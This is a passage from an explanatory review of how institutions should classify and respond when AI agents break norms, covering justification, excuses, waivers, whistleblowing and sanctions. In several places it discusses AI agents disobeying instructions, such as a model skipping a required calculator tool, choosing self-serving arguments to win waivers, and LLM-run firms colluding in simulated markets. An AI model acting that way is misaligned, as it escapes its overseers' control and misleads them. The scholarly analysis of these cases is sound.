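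Slavkovik and colleagues also report Gert's list of excuses, which consists of limited knowledge, duress, lack of time and institutional pressure. Duress and institutional pressure fit awkwardly with their scheme, which pairs excuses with unintentional violations. If a bookkeeping program backdates an invoice because an administrator has threatened to replace it, the program does so intentionally, but a human clerk in that position would often have an excuse. It seems better to treat some intentional violations as excusable.

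### When an agent may deviate

The defences discussed so far are offered after the act. An agent that can foresee having to answer for a violation also needs to judge beforehand whether its reason is good enough. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, look for criteria that can be used both before and after the act. They reject sanctions as a basis for these criteria because they think the legitimacy of a decision should determine the sanction.

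Singh and Singh take their criteria from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who communicates in public makes claims that others may challenge. They extend three of these claims from speech to conduct. Objective validity concerns the facts, subjective validity concerns the agent's beliefs and intentions, and practical validity concerns whether the act was justified in its social context. In their example, a car drives in the oncoming lane and afterwards gives the need to prevent a crash as its reason. The objective validity of this explanation depends on whether there was evidence that a collision was imminent, its subjective validity on whether the car believed so, even if falsely, and its practical validity on whether it was wise, in heavy traffic, to risk several head-on collisions to avert a minor one.

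In principle, a deviation is defensible only if it meets all three conditions. The car that unwittingly avoided the ladder meets the condition about facts but not the one about belief.

Singh and Singh then group the reasons an agent might have. It may deviate to protect the interests of the people it serves, or to promote their values, as when a car drives at night with its headlights off so that nosy neighbours cannot track its occupant. It may act in the public interest, for instance by blocking a vehicle that would otherwise obstruct an ambulance. Or it may protest against a norm. Having one of these reasons is not enough on its own. The car without headlights protects its occupant's privacy by endangering everyone else on the road, so it would presumably fail on practical validity.

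Singh and Singh use court cases instead of surveys to find out which reasons people accept. Disputes with an obvious outcome seldom reach a court, so the cases that do tend to be close, and lawyers argue over them for days or weeks. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock. Someone acting for the dock owner untied it, and the storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that necessity justified the entry. Singh and Singh classify the case under objective validity because the storm was an established fact.

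Two cases show how context limits confidentiality as a reason for a therapist's silence. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court upheld a therapist's refusal to hand over notes on sessions with a police officer who had shot and killed someone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. The psychiatrist had alerted campus police but had not warned her or her parents, and the Supreme Court of California held that the parents had a claim against him. Both therapists kept a client's confidence, at least in part, but in *Tarasoff* someone's life was in imminent danger.

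The cases don't support the framework very directly. The Vermont court concluded that Ploof's entry was not a trespass, so in its view he broke no norm, whereas Slavkovik and colleagues want the breach to stay on record even when the institution forgives it. The cases also all concern people, and Singh and Singh acknowledge that their theories and case law come from Western democracies.

To make the criteria usable by software, they propose argument schemes, which are patterns of reasoning that hold unless someone raises a good objection. The scheme for acting in a client's interest runs as follows:

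1. X ought to protect Y, an interest of X's client.
2. Deviating from norm N is one way to protect Y.
3. Therefore, X should deviate from N.

The conclusion does not follow strictly from the premises, so critical questions are needed to test whether the deviation is objectively, subjectively and practically valid. For the emergency taxi, X is the taxi, Y is the passenger's life and N is the speed limit. The questions are whether the passenger really is ill, whether the taxi believed it, and whether the minutes saved are worth the danger to people in the street. Since the second premise refers only to "one way", it should also be asked whether there was another, such as calling an ambulance. Singh and Singh expect the questions to vary by domain, and suggest that an agent could call on a human in difficult cases. More questions are needed when reasons conflict. A banker who relaxes the lending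 rules for members of his own ethnic group may be acting on his values, but he is also treating the other applicants unequally.

In their loan example, a volunteer helps poor borrowers with low literacy fill in loan applications, and a norm requires the volunteer to report the borrowers' income truthfully. Suppose the volunteer overstates a client's income to help the client buy an expensive house. This is subjectively valid, because the volunteer believes it helps, but a large monthly payment may not be in a poor client's interest. If the volunteer instead overstates the income to compensate for the bank's bias against minorities, Singh and Singh think the deviation may be valid in all three respects.

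That last judgement is open to dispute. Even if the bank is biased, the client might be unable to afford the payments. The volunteer could perhaps have reported the bank to a regulator, and a false figure hides the bias that an open complaint would expose. The two versions also differ in more than the reason, since only the second mentions a biased bank. A cleaner comparison would have two volunteers face the same biased bank with equally creditworthy clients, where only one volunteer knows about the bias. Both write down the same false income, but only the one who knows can offer the bias as a justification, while the other is like the car that missed the ladder by luck.

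### Justifying a violation by values

Practical validity does not specify how an agent should weigh one consideration against another. Slavkovik and colleagues single out Bench-Capon and Modgil from the few researchers in the field who ask when violations are permissible. In 2017, Bench-Capon and Modgil proposed that agents reason about the values that norms serve.

They model a situation as a set of states, with transitions that depend on what all the agents do together. For each value, a function labels each transition + if it promotes the value, − if it demotes it and = if it leaves it unchanged. The labels supply arguments, such as "change lane, because that promotes progress" and "stay in lane, because changing demotes safety". Arguments attack each other, and whether an attack succeeds depends on the audience, meaning a particular ranking of values. An attack succeeds only if the attacking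 argument's value ranks at least as high as the value of the argument it attacks.

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply this to the British rule of driving on the left, which serves progress and safety. A car comes up behind a stationary obstacle while another approaches in the opposite lane, and both could stop safely. Each has five options: continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. If the first car stays in its lane without stopping, it hits the obstacle. If it stops, it is safe but makes no progress. If it moves to the right, the outcome depends on the other driver, who may stop or hit it head-on. An agent that ranks safety above progress will wait. If no car is approaching, moving to the right does not reduce safety, so breaking the rule serves the values behind it better than obeying would. The same reasoning also guides how to break the rule, since mounting the pavement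 would get the car past the obstacle too, but there may be pedestrians on it.

The weak point is the ranking of values, because a reckless agent that puts progress first can construct an orderly argument for pulling out in front of the other car. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that designers must supply a ranking that society finds acceptable, and suggest deriving it from court decisions and moral stories such as fables. These sources may settle the order of only some values, so two agents could respond differently to the same situation and both be justified.

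A ranking of values at least takes account of the norm's purpose. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, treat a violation as justified when it belongs to the plan with the highest overall utility. In their earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 units. A norm requires the agent to stop distributing water for a time after detecting poison, and breaking it carries a penalty of 10. If the agent could open the hospital only by continuing to distribute water, the plan would score 15, and the violation would count as justified if no other plan scored higher. But the hospital would be giving its patients poisoned water, and the score would not reflect that harm unless the designer had set the penalty high enough. By the same reasoning, a taxi owner for whom saving ten minutes is worth more than the fine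 could call speeding justified. An institution has no reason to accept a justification based only on what the agent stood to gain.

The argument an agent gives afterwards may also omit some of the reasons it acted on. Ceci and Bianculli distinguish checking compliance after the event from deciding beforehand whether to comply, and hold that people's values and their own assessment of risk both influence that decision. A driver may truthfully cite progress and safety but omit that the road had no camera.

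### A sincere mistake about an emergency

Suppose a taxi passenger is watching a film, and the cabin microphone picks up an actor's cries of pain. The taxi's software classifies the sounds as signs of a heart attack and drives to the nearest hospital at 72 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The passenger is well, but the taxi acted on a reason that would have justified the speed if the emergency had been real.

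In Bench-Capon and Modgil's terms, the taxi ranked its values correctly but was wrong about the current state. In Singh and Singh's terms, its defence is subjectively valid but objectively invalid, so strictly it fails. But Singh and Singh also observe that people may sometimes deviate from a norm merely because they believe their interests are at risk. Their example is speeding to hospital, which officials tend to overlook if nobody gets hurt. They found no court case on this, probably because officers waive such violations before they reach a court. They infer that professionals who act on a client's behalf are expected to meet a stricter standard, since a professional who misjudges the client's interest has both broken the norm and failed the client. A taxi acting for its passenger seems closer to the professional than to a frightened driver speeding to hospital.

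Gert's test provides the best argument for calling the taxi's defence a justification. An agent can follow a rule such as "speed only in a real emergency" only by acting on evidence of one. If impartial people would publicly allow taxis to speed on strong evidence of a heart attack, they have accepted that some alarms will be false, and the taxi did what they allowed.

This argument justifies a policy of acting on strong evidence, but it does not make this particular trip permissible, because the passenger was healthy and the taxi endangered pedestrians for nothing. The taxi therefore has only an epistemic excuse. An excuse, unlike a justification, implies that something went wrong, and the operator ought to look for the fault, since every taxi with the same software may mistake the same film for a heart attack.

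It is an unusual excuse, though, because the violation was intentional. Unlike a taxi with an outdated map, which does not detect that it is speeding, this taxi had the correct limit and chose to exceed it. It was wrong only about the facts that would have justified speeding. Slavkovik and colleagues pair excuses with unintentional violations, so this case does not clearly fit their classification.

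How much the excuse covers depends on how good the evidence was. If the passenger had clutched his chest and begged for a hospital as a prank, the taxi would have had about as good evidence of an emergency as it could get, and the passenger should answer for the speeding. If the operator already knew that films triggered false alarms and had left the software unchanged, the taxi would be excused from the charge of putting speed before safety, but the operator would have to answer for negligence.

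## Classifying a violation and choosing the response

Once an institution has an agent's reason for a breach, it still has to choose a response. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure in which the institution sorts every violation into one of five classes and responds according to the class. One class is for unintentional violations. The other four are kinds of disobedience: direct disobedience, norm exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling.

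### The five classes

In direct disobedience, the agent breaks the norm because it expects to go unnoticed or thinks the violation is worth the sanction. Examples are the taxi that speeds to save time and the household robot that recharges instead of fetching its owner's beer. In a norm exception, the agent has a justification and would act the same way whether or not anyone was watching, as with the emergency taxi and the robot guide dog.

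In the example of civil disobedience, a social media platform bans users for posting explicit content and counts female nipples as explicit. Activists post images of breastfeeding and videos on breast self-examination anyway, knowing they will be banned, because they want the platform to change the rule. The troll is a driverless car that always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants the world to know that the fines are affordable.

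The classes differ in the argument the agent offers, its attitudes to publicity and the sanction, and what it expects of the institution.

| Class | Argument | Publicity | Sanction | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | None | Hides the breach | Wants to avoid it | None |
| Norm exception | Justification | Indifferent | Wants to avoid it | The norm should not apply here |
| Civil disobedience | Explanation | Wants to be seen | Accepts it | The rule should change |
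| Trolling | None | Wants to be seen | Accepts it | The sanction should change |
| Unintentional violation | Excuse | Indifferent | Wants to avoid it | None |

The first row is stricter than the paper's discussion, which allows a directly disobedient agent to offer an excuse or an explanation, but never a justification.

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an institution needs all the classes because it learns something different from each. Direct disobedience can reveal weak monitoring, and civil disobedience suggests that a norm may need reform. Recognizing exceptions keeps the institution from punishing the right conduct, and identifying trolls keeps them out of the reform process. This argument assumes that the institution has such a process. A platform that never reviews its rules could treat protesters and ordinary rule-breakers alike, because it would not use the information gained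 by distinguishing them.

### From the event to the response

The institution opens a case for each event it observes. The record has eight fields, shown here for the emergency taxi with invented details:

- Identifier: a case number.
- Actor: the taxi.
- Act: driving at 72 km/h.
- Time: 23:10.
- Context: the facts that determine which norms apply, such as the 50 km/h zone.
- Evidence: the camera image, the taxi's logs and any witness reports.
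- Account: a description of what happened. The taxi detected symptoms at 23:04 and turned towards the hospital.
- Argument: the case for a particular response, here the justification that the passenger's life was at risk. This field is optional, but if the agent refuses to give an argument, the institution records the refusal.

The institution has two sets of rules. The normative system, N, determines which norms apply, which prevails in a conflict and what counts as a breach. The enforcement policy, P, sets the sanction for each class of violation and specifies when the institution accepts an argument. When a taxi speeds because of an emergency, the traffic authority waives the fine under P but leaves the speed limit in place, so the breach stays on file. If it instead declared that the limit had not applied, its files would show a compliant taxi. From the recorded breaches, the authority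 can count how often taxis speed for emergencies, notice if one operator claims ten times as many as its rivals, and tighten its waiver policy without changing the speed limit.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The institution records the event, even if it looks lawful.
2. It uses the Detach and Breach functions to find which norms applied and which of them the agent violated. If there are none in the second group, it closes the case as obedient.
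3. If there is a breach but information is missing or inconsistent, the institution carries out triage. It looks for the information, amends the record and stores its grounds for doing so. It also tags the agent's reason as a justification, an explanation, an excuse, none or unknown. "None" means that the institution has confirmed that the agent offers no argument, and "unknown" that it cannot yet tell. New facts may show that there was no breach after all.
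4. It validates the argument. At a minimum, the argument must be relevant to the breach, consistent with the account and free of contradiction by reliable evidence.
5. It applies the waiver test, which has four conditions. There must be a breach, the agent must have offered a justification, the justification must have passed validation, and P must permit a waiver in these circumstances. If all four hold, the institution waives or reduces the sanction and classifies the case as an exception.
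6. Otherwise it goes through the remaining classes in a fixed order. A validated excuse makes the violation unintentional. Civil disobedience requires that the agent declared the breach publicly, presented it as a bid for reform, gave a validated explanation and signalled that it would accept the sanction. Trolling requires a public declaration, no argument, signs such as boasting or repeated provocation, and evidence that the agent was seeking the sanction. Everything else is direct disobedience.
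7. It sends the case to the response for its class.

A public declaration has to come from the agent. A roadside camera may help prove that a taxi was speeding, but it does not show that the taxi intended to disclose this.

In the last step, the institution responds to direct disobedience with a sanction and an audit, which may improve the monitoring. It usually responds more mildly to an unintentional violation, and may publicise the norm better or redesign a confusing interface. It sanctions protesters by default, but also creates a protest record for whoever reviews the norms. It sanctions trolls and excludes them from that review, though their conduct may lead it to reconsider its sanctions.

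If evidence arrives later, the institution may change a violation's class, but it must log the change as a re-typing. Suppose the authority waives a fine and the hospital then reports that no patient arrived. The file will contain the original waiver, the hospital's report and the new class. If an official overwrote the old entry, nobody could find out that the authority had accepted a false claim, or ask why.

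### Three taxis and a calculator

The hurrying taxi is easy to classify. The limit applied, the taxi broke it, and the operator's only explanation is that the taxi was late. With no justification, excuse or protest to consider, the authority classifies the case as direct disobedience and issues a fine. For the emergency taxi, a hospital admission record supports the justification. If P permits waivers for medical emergencies, the authority records a breach, waives the fine and classifies the case as an exception.

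The taxi that mistook an actor's cries for a heart attack fares worse. Its operator offers a relevant justification that fits the account, but the passenger tells the authority that he was well, so the justification fails validation and the taxi fails the waiver test. The violation does not count as unintentional because the taxi has offered no excuse. The taxi was not protesting, and it is not a troll because it has offered an argument. The authority has to classify it as directly disobedient, like the taxi that was merely late, although it neither hoped to escape notice nor considered the fine worth paying.

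The operator could get a more suitable response by presenting the same facts as an excuse instead of a justification. If it says the software did not know the cries came from a film, the evidence supports the excuse, and the violation is classed as unintentional. That class is also wrong, because the taxi exceeded the limit intentionally, but it leads to a milder sanction and a look at what caused the error. Triage could change the label, but it comes before validation, and the procedure does not send a failed justification back to be considered as an excuse. Adding that step would help, as would renaming the class "excused".

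A true justification can also fail. Suppose a taxi speeds to get its passenger away from an armed attacker, but P permits waivers only for medical emergencies. The authority validates the justification, finds no provision for a waiver and records direct disobedience. Like the people who write the norms, the people who write a waiver policy can't foresee every situation, so the policy would need a general clause for good reasons that nobody listed, and an official or program with the judgement to apply it.

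*Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on automatically detecting failures in records of AI agents' work, discusses a more ordinary case. A language model's instructions require it to use a calculator tool, but it does some simple arithmetic itself and gets the right answer. It may in effect be treating the tool as unnecessary and saving time or computation. The procedure would probably classify this as direct disobedience, though the model may have concealed nothing. The paper points out that designers need to distinguish mandatory instructions from advisory ones. That would settle many such cases in advance, since ignoring advice violates no norm.

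### How an agent decides whether to disobey

The agent chooses before the institution classifies anything, and it may take the likely classification into account. Slavkovik and colleagues model this choice with a theory from the philosopher Chris Tucker's *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons* (2020), in which a reason has two kinds of weight. Its justifying weight is how strongly it pushes an act towards being permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it pushes the alternative towards being impermissible.

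A reason's justifying weight can differ from its requiring weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of a restaurant meal whose pleasure makes it permissible to eat out instead of paying to feed five hungry children. That pleasure hardly makes eating out a duty, even if the money would feed only one child. It has a good deal of justifying weight and little requiring weight. An ordinary balance cannot represent this difference, because whatever pushes one pan down pushes the other up just as hard.

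Let JW(A, B) be the total justifying weight of the reasons for choosing A over B, and RW(A, B) their total requiring weight. There are two tests:

- A is acceptable against B if JW(A, B) ≥ RW(B, A).
- A is decisive against B if RW(A, B) > JW(B, A). In that case B is not acceptable against A.

If there are several options, the agent compares them in pairs, and an option is acceptable overall only if it is acceptable against every other option. If more than one acceptable option remains, the agent ranks them by a third quantity, commending weight.

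Slavkovik and colleagues apply this to an activist who can obey the platform's rule, post the image covertly or post it as an open protest. They assign the following weights to the choice between protesting and obeying:

| Reason | Supports | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to public health | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure for reform | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Taking an open stance | Protest | 2 | 1 |
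| Avoiding a ban | Obeying | 2 | 2 |
| Preserving general compliance | Obeying | 2 | 1 |

The reasons for protest have a total justifying weight of 8, which exceeds the total requiring weight of 3 for obeying, so protest is acceptable. Their total requiring weight of 5 also exceeds the justifying weight of 4 for obeying, so protest is decisive. Protest is also acceptable and decisive when compared with covert posting, because its justifying weight of 6 exceeds covert posting's requiring weight of 4, and its requiring weight of 4 exceeds covert posting's justifying weight of 3. The activist therefore posts openly.

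The weights are invented, and changing them can change the result. If the justifying weight of avoiding a ban rises from 2 to 3, the second comparison becomes 5 against 5. Protest is then still acceptable but no longer decisive, so obeying is acceptable too. A single scale that compared only justifying weights would still favour protest, by 8 to 5. With the second scale, a harsher sanction can make obeying acceptable without making protest wrong.

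Comparing options in pairs matters because a reason's weight can depend on the alternative. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises Tucker's theory and applies it to one of his examples, in which someone who has promised to meet a friend at a café passes a burning building with a child inside. They can keep the promise, save the child but suffer severe burns, or stand and watch. Watching is acceptable compared with the rescue, because avoiding burns has a justifying weight of 500 and saving the child has a requiring weight of 100. But going to the café also avoids the burns, so watching has a weight of 0 against that option, while the promise has a requiring weight of 25. Watching is therefore unacceptable overall, and the café and the rescue are both acceptable.

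Berker argues in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* that the distinction between the two kinds of weight is not well founded. He holds that a reason's weight cannot be defined by the overall verdict it helps to produce, and that the proposals for combining the two weights lead to wildly implausible verdicts. Tucker acknowledges that adding weights is also disputed, partly because overlapping reasons may be counted twice. This could happen in the activist's case if reform matters mainly because it would improve public health, since the first two rows of the table would then describe much the same benefit. Without the second row, protest has a requiring weight of 3 against a justifying weight of 4 for obeying, so the case for protest is no longer decisive.

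The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains that accounts of weighing reasons describe the structure of a perspective such as morality, and do not directly tell people how to deliberate. Slavkovik and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by borrowing only the structure. But their model does not determine the weights, so a taxi could give its passenger's impatience enormous weight. Bench-Capon and Modgil's ranking of values uses no numbers but has a similar problem. The model describes how an agent might reach a decision, and the institution needs another standard to judge whether the decision was defensible.

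### Does a justified exception break the norm?

In the table of features, an exception is a case where the agent expects that the norm should not apply, but under the waiver test, the norm did apply and the agent broke it. Slavkovik and colleagues reconcile these descriptions by treating the first as the agent's expectation and the second as the institution's way of handling the exception.

That is consistent, but the result depends on how the norms are worded. If the speed limit has an emergency clause, the emergency taxi is recorded as obedient. Without the clause, the same trip is recorded as a waived breach. The difference could matter to an insurer, or to a regulator that counts breaches before renewing a licence. It could also disadvantage an agent that sincerely believes the limit does not apply, because it may see nothing to justify and offer no argument.

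The standard for a justification is also unclear. Slavkovik and colleagues write that the agent must show that obeying the norm was not feasible within the existing normative system. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* similarly requires a justification to show why another decision would not have been possible. Taken literally, this standard would rule out the emergency taxi's justification, because the taxi could have driven at 50 km/h. It would also make a justification hard to distinguish from an excuse in Slavkovik and colleagues' narrow sense. A better reading is that the agent must show that obeying would have sacrificed something more important than what the norm protects.

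*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* gives more guidance on evidence. A robot that refuses a command as unsafe should support the refusal with a safety analysis. If it says the task was impossible, it should supply a trace of what it tried and what happened. If it appeals to a norm, it should cite the norm and the reasons for it. Slavkovik and colleagues' minimal validation lacks these requirements and could usefully adopt them.

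### Mixed motives

By default, each violation gets one class and one response. This prevents an agent from being both punished and pardoned for the same breach, but an agent can have more than one reason for a violation. Suppose an activist posts a self-examination video because a friend has found a lump, and adds a public statement that the platform should change its rule. The platform accepts the medical justification and waives the ban. Because the waiver test comes before the test for civil disobedience, the platform closes the case without creating a protest record.

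Accepted exceptions can be evidence against a norm. If the traffic authority waives a thousand fines on one road because taxis use it to reach a hospital, the limit there should probably be reviewed. The waived breaches are recorded, but the procedure sends only protests to the people who review the norms. It would be better to decide separately whether to impose a sanction and whether to review the norm, so that one case could lead to both a waiver and a review.

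The rule is also ambiguous when one event breaches several norms. Slavkovik and colleagues state it for each breach, but their algorithm returns one class for the whole event. If an emergency taxi speeds and also hits a parked car and drives off, its passenger's illness may justify the speeding but not the hit-and-run, so the authority would have to split the event into two cases.

### Who has to prove what

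Direct disobedience is intentional by definition, but it is also the default class. An agent can therefore be placed in it without any evidence of intent, because its records were lost in a crash or because it is too simple to produce an argument. If triage cannot resolve an unknown reason, Slavkovik and colleagues have the classifier proceed conservatively, which in practice means classifying the violation as direct disobedience. This differs little from strict liability when the penalty is a small fixed fine, but it is more serious if the finding leads a company to withdraw its product. A separate class for undetermined cases would be more accurate.

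The burden may be too light for an agent that does offer an argument. The minimal test requires only that no reliable evidence contradicts the argument, so an operator benefits when evidence is scarce. If nobody had interviewed the passenger who was watching the film, the authority would have had no grounds to reject the claim of a heart attack and would have waived the fine. An operator that invents a passenger's chest pains might also have its fine waived. The enforcement policy could demand positive evidence, such as a hospital record, but some honest agents could not then prove their case.

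An agent that knows the procedure has an incentive to choose its argument by the response it will get. It may get a waiver by offering a justification or a milder sanction by offering an excuse, but it gains nothing by admitting to haste. Since trolling requires that the agent offer no argument, a troll can avoid that classification by adding a slogan about reform. If it also welcomes the sanction, the institution may well send it to the reform process as a protester. The car with the rich owner barely qualifies as a troll, because its owner is described as indifferent to punishment, while the test requires evidence that the agent sought it.

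Checking the argument against the agent's own account is a weak safeguard, since both may come from the same source. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compared the reasoning of eight language models on moral dilemmas with the justifications they gave for their decisions. The two followed the same pattern of argument in only 58 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the dilemma. A justification can be sound and still differ from the reasoning that preceded the decision, because a good decision can have several arguments in its favour. Slavkovik and colleagues, however, require a justification to be grounded in the decision-making process.

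### When the institution is wrong

Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure implicitly assumes the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave appeals to future work. But a camera may misread a speed, an official may apply the wrong limit, and validation may reject a true claim. Errors in the agent's favour are harder to discover, because triage starts only after the institution has found a breach. If a missing fact would have revealed a breach, the institution may never learn of it.

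The earlier paper *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes one form an appeal might take, a dialogue between a person affected by a decision and a representative of the system that made it. The person may argue that the decision rests on a factual error, applies the wrong norm, or puts something in the wrong category, for instance by counting adult children as dependants. Other grounds include unfairness and different treatment of a similar case.

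Each side has to answer the other's last argument with a stronger one. Suppose a taxi operator disputes a fine. The authority asserts that the fine is due, and the operator denies it, which amounts to asking why. The authority replies that the taxi was going 72 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and produces the camera reading. The operator responds with a test showing that the camera reads 25 km/h too high. If the authority has no stronger answer, the appeal succeeds.

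This would fit the procedure quite well, since a successful appeal could return the case to the step where the error occurred, and the institution would log any change of class as a re-typing. But someone still has to decide which arguments are stronger. Dignum and colleagues also note that automatic or computer-aided arbitration would need a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence, and that people should perhaps be able to contest the list. Otherwise, an institution could win many appeals by excluding valid arguments, such as that its camera was faulty.

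### Whistleblowers

Slavkovik and colleagues leave out whistleblowing, in which an agent breaks a duty of secrecy to expose wrongdoing. A whistleblower may act anonymously and usually wants an investigation rather than a change to the secrecy rule, so whistleblowing does not fit the conditions for civil disobedience. Unless the enforcement policy permits a waiver, an anonymous whistleblower would count as directly disobedient.

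*Whistleblowing and the machine*, by four of the same five researchers, outlines a separate route for reports about the company that makes or deploys an agent. Suppose a fleet-management program discovers that its company is disabling brake warnings. The program qualifies for protection only if it had privileged access to the information and its allegation of wrongdoing is non-trivial, coherent and not contradicted by reliable evidence. It must also use an authorised channel, starting with the company's own compliance office. It may go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter is urgent.

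If the report qualifies, the institution replaces the program's name with a pseudonym, stores its identity in a protected vault, logs every access to the vault and opens an investigation. If the program breaches its duty of secrecy through a reporting channel but does not meet every condition, the institution treats the report as an unauthorised disclosure and sanctions the program.

The formal rule and the accompanying text differ on what happens if the compliance office does nothing. The text permits escalation in that case, but the rule permits it only in urgent cases. Under the rule alone, a program that reported the brakes to the compliance office, waited a month and then told the regulator could face a sanction for the second report. The rule needs a further condition for reports that the first recipient has ignored.

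### Untested in practice

Slavkovik and colleagues did not test their procedure empirically. They argue that they would have learned less about its weaknesses from a toy system in a narrow domain than from conceptual analysis. That is reasonable for finding weaknesses, since anyone can discover the misclassified film taxi by following the rules on paper. But analysis cannot show how often real cases end up in the default class, or whether two officials with the same file would choose the same class. If officials often disagreed about who was a protester and who was a troll, an agent's access to the reform process would depend on who read its file. Researchers could test agreement without building a system, by giving the same case files to several people and comparing their answers.

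## How sanctions and waivers work in practice

A sanction deals with only part of what goes wrong in a breach. Suppose a customer tells a travel-booking program not to book night flights, and its operator's rules require it to follow customers' instructions. If the program books her on a night flight anyway, the operator could suspend it, but she would still be on the wrong flight.

Cranefield and Oren take four remedies from Gibbons's work on social accountability, which includes what the public expects when services fail. Redress corrects the error or reaches the intended result another way, for instance by moving the customer to a morning flight. Compensation pays for the harm, such as the taxi fare if she has already landed at three in the morning. A sanction penalises whoever was responsible. A guarantee of non-repetition changes the system, perhaps by making the program show each booking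 to the customer before it pays.

Whoever grants a waiver should specify which of these remedies it covers. If every daytime flight was full and the customer had to be home for a funeral, the institution may waive the penalty, but the operator may still owe her the taxi fare.

Sometimes a repair makes the sanction unnecessary. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) describe a plaza where littering is a violation. Littering activates a second norm, which requires the agent to pick up the rubbish by a deadline, and the agent is fined only if it misses that deadline. Their logic labels each violation with the time it occurred, so an agent that litters three times can repair one violation and pay fines for the other two. An agent that cleans up in time need not explain itself, so the institution avoids an inquiry. The method does not work for violations that cannot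 be undone, such as speeding past a school.

Sanctions against software include removing an agent, suspending its permissions, lowering its reputation so that others rely on it less, and fining its operator. Yan, Nardin and colleagues also count rewards for compliance as sanctions in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), which builds on a classification that Nardin and colleagues published in 2016. Singh and Singh note that a change in trust or reputation can be either a penalty or a reward.

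The 2016 work also describes five roles in how an institution applies sanctions. A Detector notices conduct that a norm regulates. An Evaluator decides whether it was a breach and which sanction to apply, if any, taking earlier decisions into account. An Executor applies the sanction, a Controller monitors whether it worked, and a Legislator revises the norms and sanctions. The Controller is easy to leave out, but a platform needs one to notice when, for example, suspending a program every week isn't correcting its fault.

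### When the agent learns nothing and the operator pays

Unlike most people who are fined, an agent built on a language model may not remember being sanctioned, because using the model does not by itself change it, and the agent may begin each task with no memory of the last. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases shared by several agents, addresses this by letting agents and operators look up the rules and their own sanction status. Ignorance of either is then no excuse, which seems fair when checking takes a fraction of a second.

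Removal and suspension work even on an agent that learns nothing, because they take away its means of repeating the breach. But an operator may be able to start the same program again under a new name, so the institution needs to know who the operator is. In *Deliberative Curation*, the institution notifies the operator at the higher levels of sanction, and the operator can pause the agent, fix the problem and resume. The operator can also report that an agent is broken, which puts it in quarantine. The ordinary sanctions then apply only if nobody repairs it in time.

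Designers can also penalize an agent during training, which shapes its later choices directly, unlike a fine imposed after deployment. An article on AIhub describes a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, that guarantees a punishment for each norm violation. An earlier version rewarded compliance instead, and in some scenarios the agent either ignored the norms or put off its task, whatever rewards the designers chose.

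Most fines for what software does will fall on a person or company. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, describe a pairing in which the agent provides the convenience of automation and its principal, a human or an organisation, is accountable for what the agent does. Slavkovik and colleagues likewise hold that a sanction can matter without falling on the violating agent, because the operator may respond by repairing, retraining or replacing the agent. To choose among these, the operator has to know why the agent broke the norm. The operator may also be unable to repair the agent, for instance if it rents the underlying model from another company and controls only the instructions.

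The operator may also decide that paying is cheaper. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a sufficient condition for deterring firms from colluding:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that evidence of it leads to enforcement, and S is the expected loss from the sanction. If collusion brings in an extra 20 a round and the institution acts on the evidence a quarter of the time, S must be at least 80. The condition assumes that whoever chooses the conduct also bears the loss. If a program makes the choice and its operator pays, the program has no reason to avoid the fine unless its goals or instructions include saving the operator's money.

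### Fines and peer punishment in experiments

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much to produce of two products. The firms tend to divide the market, each specialising in one product, even though nobody instructs them to. The experiment compared firms under no rules, firms whose prompts prohibited collusion, and firms under active enforcement. Under enforcement, a firm that showed signs of dividing the market faced a warning, then a fine, then suspension, and each penalty came with a way to regain good standing.

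With 90 runs in each condition, severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs without rules to 5.6 per cent with enforcement. The written prohibition alone did not reliably reduce it. So a sanction can influence a language model without retraining, provided the model is told about the sanction and has a goal that the sanction threatens. Each round, the firms under enforcement received a notice of their status, the penalties and how to recover. The three conditions do not separate the effect of the fines from the effect of this advice. The study also measured collusion by the same kind of market pattern that triggered enforcement, so it could have missed firms that colluded in other ways.

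Punishment by other agents has worked less well. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round game. Each player received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group did best if everyone contributed, even though each player could earn more by contributing nothing. In one version, players could also spend a token to take three from another player.

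The option to punish lowered the models' final-round contributions at all six sizes tested, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens in earlier studies. Three of the mid-sized models tended to punish the players who had contributed most, though the largest model punished low contributors. Teo warns that the choice of targets was unstable, and the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also studied peer sanctions in such a game and found that reasoning models cooperated less.

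Teo's players did not have to give a reason for punishing anyone, and the target did not learn who had done it. An agent needs to know what a sanction is for in order to learn the intended lesson from it. Without that information, a player who lost tokens after a generous contribution might reasonably conclude that it should contribute less.

### False reports as a weapon

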